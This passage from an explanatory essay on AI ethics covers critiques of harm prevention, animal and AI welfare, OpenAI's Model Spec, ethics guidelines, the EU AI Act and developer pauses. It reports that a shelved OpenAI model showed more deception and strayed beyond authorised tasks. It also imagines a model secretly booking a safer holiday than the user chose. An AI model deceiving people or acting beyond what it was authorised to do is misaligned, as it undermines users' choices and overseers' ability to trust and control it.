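Mühlhoff's questions are good for finding such cases, but they don't settle which distributions of power are fair, since every useful tool gives somebody power. Mühlhoff also undervalues bug-fixing. Correcting a biased hiring model immediately helps the people it would have turned down, while reforming the industry may take decades.

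Nemorin and Bonami (2026), in *AI ethics through a decolonial lens*, make a similar complaint about relations between countries, arguing that mainstream AI ethics rests on Western thought and reproduces colonial hierarchies. People in poorer countries supply data for AI and get little in return, and the minerals in its hardware often come from conflict zones or places under environmental stress. A law such as the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by how risky they are to use, does little to address harm from mining those minerals.

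Nemorin and Bonami want local communities to control their own data and non-Western traditions to help shape the rules. They admit that their paper isn't a full answer. Their remark that "ethics itself is a Western construct" is hard to reconcile with the non-Western moral traditions they want to include, but their complaint about who writes the rules doesn't depend on that remark.

A common reply to all these critics is that injustice is a kind of harm, so harm prevention already covers it. Mühlhoff himself refers to "harms to the political community", and Smuha counts damage to equality as societal harm. The reply works well for an injured miner, but less well for exploitation that leaves both sides better off.

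Suppose a company pays people in a poor country $2 an hour to label images, when their best alternative pays $1, and makes $40 profit on each hour of their work. The workers are better off than they would be without the job, so on the counterfactual account of harm the company has not harmed them. Many people would still call the pay unfair. We could instead compare the workers' pay with a fair wage, much as Beckers and colleagues compare outcomes with what a person could reasonably expect, and say that the workers are harmed. But then we have to work out what a fair wage is, which is a question about justice that calling the shortfall a harm doesn't help to answer.

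### Flourishing

The philosopher Shannon Vallor asks what sort of people we become by living with technology. In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), she argues that nobody can predict new technologies well enough to write all the rules in advance, so people need good character to deal with whatever comes. She draws on Aristotle, Confucius and Buddhism to recommend traits such as honesty, self-control, courage and care.

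People acquire these traits through practice, which AI may take away. Someone who looks after a sick parent can learn patience and empathy. If a robot did all the caring, the parent might be comfortable and the son or daughter happier, so it would be odd to say the robot had harmed either of them. Vallor would say the son or daughter had still lost a chance to become a better person.

Caring for a parent can also exhaust and impoverish people, and Vallor accepts that a robot could help by giving carers a rest. The harder problem is that people disagree about what a good life is. If a company trained its chatbot to improve the characters of its billion users, it would be imposing its own view of good character on all of them. Vallor partly answers this by drawing on three traditions, because a trait that Aristotle, Confucius and the Buddha all admired is less likely to be a local prejudice.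 Her approach seems more useful to a school or a profession, which has to train people's characters anyway, than to a regulator deciding what to ban.

### The case for putting harm first

Many philosophers think that duties not to harm people are stricter than duties to help them. A surgeon may not kill a healthy person and use the organs to save five others. Warren Quinn's explanation, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, is that people have a stronger right against others doing them harm than against others allowing it. Fiona Woollard, in *If This Is My Body*, argues that a thing belongs to a person only if they have special authority over it. If others could use someone's body whenever that did more good, it would not really belong to that person.

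Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, believe that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, according to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. They would release the cancer tool, which saves 600 people and kills 100. A strict duty not to harm need not forbid this, because, unlike in the surgeon's case, the people who take the risk also get the benefit. With the tool, the chance that someone who has a scan will die from a missed tumour falls from 2,000 to 1,500 in a million, so everyone could sensibly agree to it beforehand.

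This changes if the mistakes fall mainly on one group. Suppose 100,000 of the million people belong to a minority that the training data represent badly. Without the tool, 200 of them die. The tool saves 20 of these but kills 80 others in the minority, so 260 die. Among everyone else, deaths fall from 1,800 to 1,240. The total is still 500 lower, but members of the minority would have good reason to refuse the tool. A strict duty not to harm explains why the hospital shouldn't use it on them until somebody fixes it, though it may use it on other patients.

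A regulator who bans the tool for everyone may also be doing more than letting people die. Like the thief in Hanna's example who stole a patient's medicine, the regulator would stop help that someone else wants to give.

The strict duty can forbid almost everything if people take it too far. Even a trip to the shops changes who meets whom and so affects who is born, and some of the distant consequences will be terrible. *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025) cites an argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that doing good does not have the special moral significance of doing harm. If so, unforeseeable benefits can't cancel out the harms, even if they are just as likely, and the safest course is to do nothing. Anyone who wants to keep the strict duty probably has to limit it to harms that people could have foreseen. A company releasing a general-purpose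 model would then be responsible for the misuse it could have expected, but not for every later consequence.

A more practical argument for putting harm first is that people agree more readily about what is bad than about what is good. The philosopher Bernard Gert thought that all rational people want to avoid death, pain, disability, and the loss of freedom or pleasure, unless they have a reason not to. People who disagree about whether a good life needs religion or children can still agree that a self-driving car should have working brakes.

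But this agreement covers only fairly obvious harms. In the study by Li and colleagues described earlier, people rating chatbot requests disagreed widely about borderline ones. Stretching "harm" to include unfair pay, unchecked power and weaker character can answer most of the critics, but it loses much of the agreement that made harm an attractive starting point.

### Who can be harmed

Preventing harm also requires deciding whose harm counts. In *Seen but overlooked*, Mona Giersberg (2026) argues that AI ethics has neglected animals. Most people accept that animals' interests count to some extent, as animal welfare laws show. AI already affects those interests, since farms use sensor-controlled feeding stations and vets use software that detects pain in cats. So people who develop and use such systems should take the animals' interests into account.

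An AI camera system in a barn can lead to more animals suffering, although developers often assume it can only do them good. Suppose a farmer has 10,000 hens, of which 10% are lame. The system detects lameness early and cuts the rate to 5%, but it also saves so much labour that the farmer expands to 30,000 hens. Each hen is now less likely to be lame, yet the number of lame hens has risen from 1,000 to 1,500. Whether the system harmed the extra hens is another case of Parfit's non-identity problem, because they would not have existed without it.

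Giersberg wants vets, behavioural biologists and animal welfare scientists to represent animals when people plan such systems. Existing principles offer them little support, since "dignity" and "privacy" usually mean human dignity and privacy. Floridi and colleagues quote one exception, the Montreal Declaration, which says AI should promote "the well-being of all sentient creatures".

That wording still excludes rivers and forests, which feel nothing. Nemorin and Bonami want AI ethics to include the Earth as well as "more-than-humans". One can justify protecting a river from a data centre's waste water because people and fish need it. To test whether there is any further reason to protect nature, the philosopher Richard Routley imagined in 1973 the last person on Earth destroying every plant and animal before dying. Many people feel that this would be wrong even if no creature suffered. They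 may be right, but it is hard to say what would be worse off. An ecosystem has no single interest, since a flood that kills its trees may help its reeds.

The most disputed candidates for moral concern are AI systems themselves. Mühlhoff rejects the idea that they could be moral patients, meaning beings whose treatment matters for their own sake, and thinks the idea helps the industry by making its products seem more impressive. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, however, argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have interests of their own, and that companies should start assessing their models for this.

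Mühlhoff's point about who benefits does not settle whether models have feelings. A company may gain publicity from claiming that its model has feelings, but it would also save money by denying it, since it could then run millions of copies without worrying about their welfare. A chatbot's statements about its feelings are poor evidence either way, because it learned to talk about feelings from human writing. Precautions with few drawbacks seem reasonable while the question is open. For example, in 2025 Anthropic let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, which does users little harm even if the models feel nothing.

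### How OpenAI ranks its aims

A developer has to rank at least some of these aims, because its models have to act. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) introduced a new version of the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The new version has five main values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

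Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation. The model should work out what people actually want and help them get it. Users and developers can change most of the rules, but firm limits apply where people need protection. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that minimising harm means respecting these limits and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

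The model's purpose is therefore faithfulness, but faithfulness doesn't always take priority. The model should refuse to help a user make a bioweapon, however clear the user's intention is. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) described human safety and human rights as "paramount" to the company's mission, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that the new version left these red lines unchanged.

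"Harm minimization" is a slightly misleading name for this. A model that tried to minimise harm might refuse to book a skiing holiday, or secretly book a safer one instead. The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished goals, which a person tries to achieve as far as possible, from side constraints, which limit what they may do in pursuing their goals. In OpenAI's scheme, the firm limits are side constraints. Where those limits don't apply, harm is one consideration among several. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but should leave the decision to them.

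OpenAI treats doing good in much the same way. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. If models decided which instructions to obey according to what OpenAI thought was good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for everyone. The same worry applies to a chatbot that tries to improve its users' characters. But OpenAI can't avoid all such questions, because it still sets the firm limits on its models.

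Mowshowitz points out that the five values often conflict. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. OpenAI also removed instructions to be kind, be curious and love humanity, which it regarded largely as guidance on style. Mowshowitz thinks this was a mistake. He contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue and is closer to Vallor's approach.

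The new version also lets users override the principle that a model should control and disclose the side effects of its actions. Mowshowitz regrets this, though it may make little difference in practice. Side effects often fall on third parties who have not consented. For now, the Model Spec is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of its models' behaviour, since the company admits that the models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

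## How the aims are put into practice

A principle constrains a company only once somebody has turned it into a requirement, a test and a sanction. Suppose a government adopts the principle that recruitment software should be fair. It could require the software to shortlist every group at a rate at least four-fifths that of the most successful group, a rule of thumb that American federal agencies adopted in 1978. An auditor then tests one product and finds that it shortlists 200 of 1,000 men (20%) and 60 of 500 women (12%). The women's rate is only three-fifths of the men's, so the product fails, and the government can fine the vendor or stop the sale.

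Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that people who agree on a principle may not agree on the rules derived from it, so each step needs its own justification. An employer might accept the principle but reject the requirement because it thinks comparing error rates is fairer than comparing shortlisting rates, and a tool often can't equalise both. The test also has a weakness, since an employer could pass it by interviewing women it doesn't intend to hire.

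### The wave of guidelines

In the late 2010s, companies, governments and campaign groups wrote many principles but few tests. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 sets of guidelines, 88% of them published after 2016. No principle appeared in all of them, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Beneficence appeared in 41. Jobin and colleagues concluded that preventing harm took priority over doing good in the guidelines, and thought this might partly reflect a general human tendency to give more weight to bad things.

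The documents mostly interpreted harm as discrimination, loss of privacy or bodily injury, and less often as lost skills or long-term damage to society. Some said AI should never cause foreseeable harm, while others said developers should weigh risks against benefits. More than a third of the documents came from the United States or Britain, and none came from an individual country in Africa or South America.

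Many of these principles resemble those of medical ethics, which have influenced doctors. Mittelstadt doubts that they will work as well for AI. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a duty to put the patient first. An AI developer may sell a model to an insurer, which uses it on people whom the developer never meets and whose interests conflict with the insurer's. Doctors also have centuries of professional standards to draw on, and hospitals have committees and precedents for turning principles into decisions. A doctor who behaves badly can lose their licence, whereas a programmer expelled from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the main professional bodies in computing, can keep working.

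Medicine didn't start with these advantages, though. The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847, but modern rules on research came only after abuses such as the Nazi experiments and the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI guidelines were only a few years old when Mittelstadt wrote, so their weakness then doesn't prove that they can't improve. But doctors often tightened their rules after people had suffered, so medicine's history isn't very reassuring for anyone who wants to prevent harm. Mittelstadt suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, which would at least mean that they could lose their licenses.

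More specific guidelines would also help. In *All that glitters is not gold*, Rees and Müller (2022) compared documents from Google, the British government, the EU and the IEEE, an engineers' association. All four documents paired broad principles with requirements, but many requirements were hard to check. Rees and Müller liken demanding "robust" AI to telling a person to be good, and want such documents to include something measurable.

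### "Useless" principles and ethics washing

*The uselessness of AI ethics* (Munn, 2022) calls the principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. They are meaningless because a company can define "fairness" or "well-being" to suit a product it has already designed. They are isolated because the engineers who should apply them took courses that largely ignore ethics and work in an industry that does the same. They are toothless because nobody is penalized for breaking them. For example, the council of outside experts that Google announced in 2019 to review its AI projects had no power to stop one. Munn thinks writing principles is dangerous as well as fruitless, because it uses money and effort that could go into work on oppression or practical matters such as accuracy and auditing.

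But an auditor needs to know what to look for. Checking a recruitment tool's errors separately for men and women, for example, already relies on a principle of fairness. Some voluntary guidelines have also influenced legislation. The EU's AI Act of 2024 draws on ethics guidelines published in 2019 by an expert group that the European Commission appointed. Munn's criticism applies better to principles that nobody develops further.

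Other critics suspect that the guidelines are "ethics washing", which means publishing principles to look responsible and put off regulation. *Ethics as attention to context* (Resseguier and Rodrigues, 2021) argues that AI ethics has become a softer version of law, which suits companies because principles restrict them less than legal limits would. *Politics by Automatic Means?* (Cole, Cant and colleagues, 2022) cites a catalogue of 173 sets of principles, of which only eight were binding. It also criticizes the debate for treating people as citizens and consumers but seldom as workers.

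The catalogue is good evidence that most principles had no legal force, but it doesn't show why people wrote them. Private companies issued only 19 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed. Others came from data protection authorities, human rights groups and a trade union federation, which had little reason to keep regulators away. Even an insincere promise can be useful to a regulator. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, for instance, partly alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, a claim that would be harder to make against a company that had promised nothing.

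### Whether stated ethics changes conduct

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 11 workplace dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. About half saw the ACM's code of ethics, while the rest read only that their imaginary employer had strong ethical standards. The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers for any dilemma.

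One dilemma resembled the "Dieselgate" scandal, in which Volkswagen's software reduced a car's pollution only when it detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics, 21 were willing to write cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see it.

With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It also compared the code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no mention of ethics. More encouragingly, none of the nineteen students who mentioned recognising the Volkswagen case would write the software. They may already have cared more about ethics, but it may also be easier to learn from a scandal than from a list of principles. Mittelstadt cites a review of earlier research that found codes affect behaviour only if organisations build them into their culture and enforce them.

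In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) examined why organisations abandon AI systems. They first reviewed academic papers, journalism and industry reports, and sorted the possible reasons into six categories: ethical concerns, feedback from people with a stake in the system, problems during development, organisational problems, lack of resources, and legal concerns. They then looked for these reasons in 91 abandoned systems from a public repository of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies, and in a survey of 28 practitioners, who described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that they thought should have been.

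Ethical concerns were a contributing factor in 81 of the 91 repository cases but in only 3 of the 17 survey cases. In the survey, practitioners mentioned problems during development in 14 cases, organisational problems in nine, and lack of resources in nine.

Neither figure measures how often ethical concerns stop a project, because the repository collects scandals, where such concerns are bound to be common, and the survey is tiny. The repository does show, however, that in 77 of its 91 cases the organisation abandoned the system after it was already in use. Ethical objections therefore seem to have ended many systems only once the public could see what was wrong with them, which is late if the aim is to prevent harm. Some abandoned projects also return. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued operating them in Pittsburgh.

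Chappidi and Singh suggest using cost to discourage harmful projects. A manager who would ignore an ethical objection may take an estimate of the likely fines seriously. When Stanford University withdrew the language model Alpaca, critics worried about misinformation, but the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of running it.

### The EU's AI Act

O'Hara (2026) remarks in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics* that "there is no legal demand to be ethical". But the EU's AI Act makes some of the field's demands legally binding. It bans a few practices outright and permits "high-risk" uses on conditions such as managing risks, keeping records and allowing human oversight. It requires openness about some other uses, including chatbots and deepfakes, and does not regulate most AI systems. A company that engages in a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide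 turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's official guide, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices and the main high-risk uses. These cover harm to individuals, groups and society, though the law doesn't sort them by who is harmed.

| Main level of harm | Banned | High-risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals | Harmful manipulation; sexual images of people without their consent | Robot-assisted surgery; exam scoring |
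| Groups | Using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics | CV sorting; credit scoring |
| Society | Building face databases by indiscriminate scraping; live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions | Safety of transport and other infrastructure; systems meant to influence how people vote |

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after searching for a face from old surveillance footage, so a ban on live recognition would not have stopped them. The Act classes such searches as high-risk and forbids police from relying solely on a match to make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone. Detroit's settlement with Williams imposed much the same safeguard.

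A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Act uses "systemic risk" for dangers from the most capable of these models that could seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It presumes that a model is in this most capable group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it against attack and report serious incidents. The threshold is easy to apply but is only a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with less computing.

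The timetable has changed since 2024. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, lists the current main dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
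| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI "nudification"; labelling rules for content generators already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws |

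The rules for hiring and credit scoring were due in August 2026 but were delayed, partly because the official technical standards for testing compliance were not ready. Following these standards is the easiest way for companies to show that they comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

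Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the amendments only postponed the problem, because they left the excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. This may be true for a small company that has to meet those demands. But the delay also leaves job applicants and borrowers without the Act's protection for another 16 months. It therefore satisfies neither Raposo, who wants lighter demands, nor the applicants and borrowers, who would want the demands to apply sooner.

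### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has drawn up a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It describes the treaty as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind, and counted 21 signatories by 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty's human rights protections mainly concern individuals, its rule against discrimination concerns groups, and its provisions on democracy and the rule of law concern society.

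According to the Council of Europe, the treaty takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council member states. The EU ratified it in May 2026 but is not a member state, so it counts towards the five ratifications but not towards the three from member states. In June, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still gave no date for the treaty to take effect for the EU.

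Governments can also choose whether to extend the treaty's obligations to private companies or deal with the risks through "other appropriate measures", the option Ukraine has chosen, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The treaty sets no fines and creates no court, so its effect on a company will depend mostly on national law.

### Harms the law leaves out

Neither the Act nor the treaty covers national defence, and both make exceptions for national security. The bans on manipulation and surveillance therefore don't protect people from a system that a government uses only for defence or national security.

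The Act also does little about the cumulative effects of lawful AI, the gap that Sweden's trade agency pointed out. It doesn't stop ten employers from relying on the same hiring model, or a law firm from replacing its trainees with AI. Its rules on biased data mainly concern safety, fundamental rights and unlawful discrimination, so they offer little protection to the late-night borrowers described earlier.

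The ban on harmful manipulation covers companion chatbots, but the main other requirement is to tell users that the chatbot is an AI. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, notes that the recent postponement doesn't affect this duty. Disclosure helps prevent deception, but a teenager can know that a character is a machine and still become dangerously attached to it.

Some of these gaps are defensible. It would be hard to write a rule requiring each law firm to preserve its profession, and taxes or public training schemes might work better. The gap in protection for companion chatbot users is harder to defend, because a regulator can identify both the product and the people at risk.

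### Restraint by developers

The Act and the treaty largely exempt research and testing before release, so developers mostly decide for themselves whether to train a powerful model and whether to hold back a finished one.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, explained that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. The decision, unlike the Model Spec, shows that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a model that misbehaves.

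OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. A sceptic can reply that the company sets those requirements itself and could relax them when a competitor gets ahead. The interruption was also short, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. It will wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research, but smaller-scale research continues.

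In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days. The small effect isn't surprising, because Anthropic's researchers can keep making progress on a smaller scale and other companies don't have to wait. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from a model of future progress, and it doesn't cover the pause on releases or the 14-day wait.

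Amodei and the forecasters may both be right, because his case for the delay depends on what Anthropic's staff can fix in six weeks, while the forecast concerns when dangerous capabilities will arrive. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reports that some insiders at the two companies think training should stop, while others think the problems are fixable. METR attributed the low risk from Anthropic's mid-2026 models mainly to their limited capabilities. If limited capabilities are still the main protection, two or three extra days add very little, and the delay will have been worthwhile only if Anthropic's safeguards are substantially better by January.
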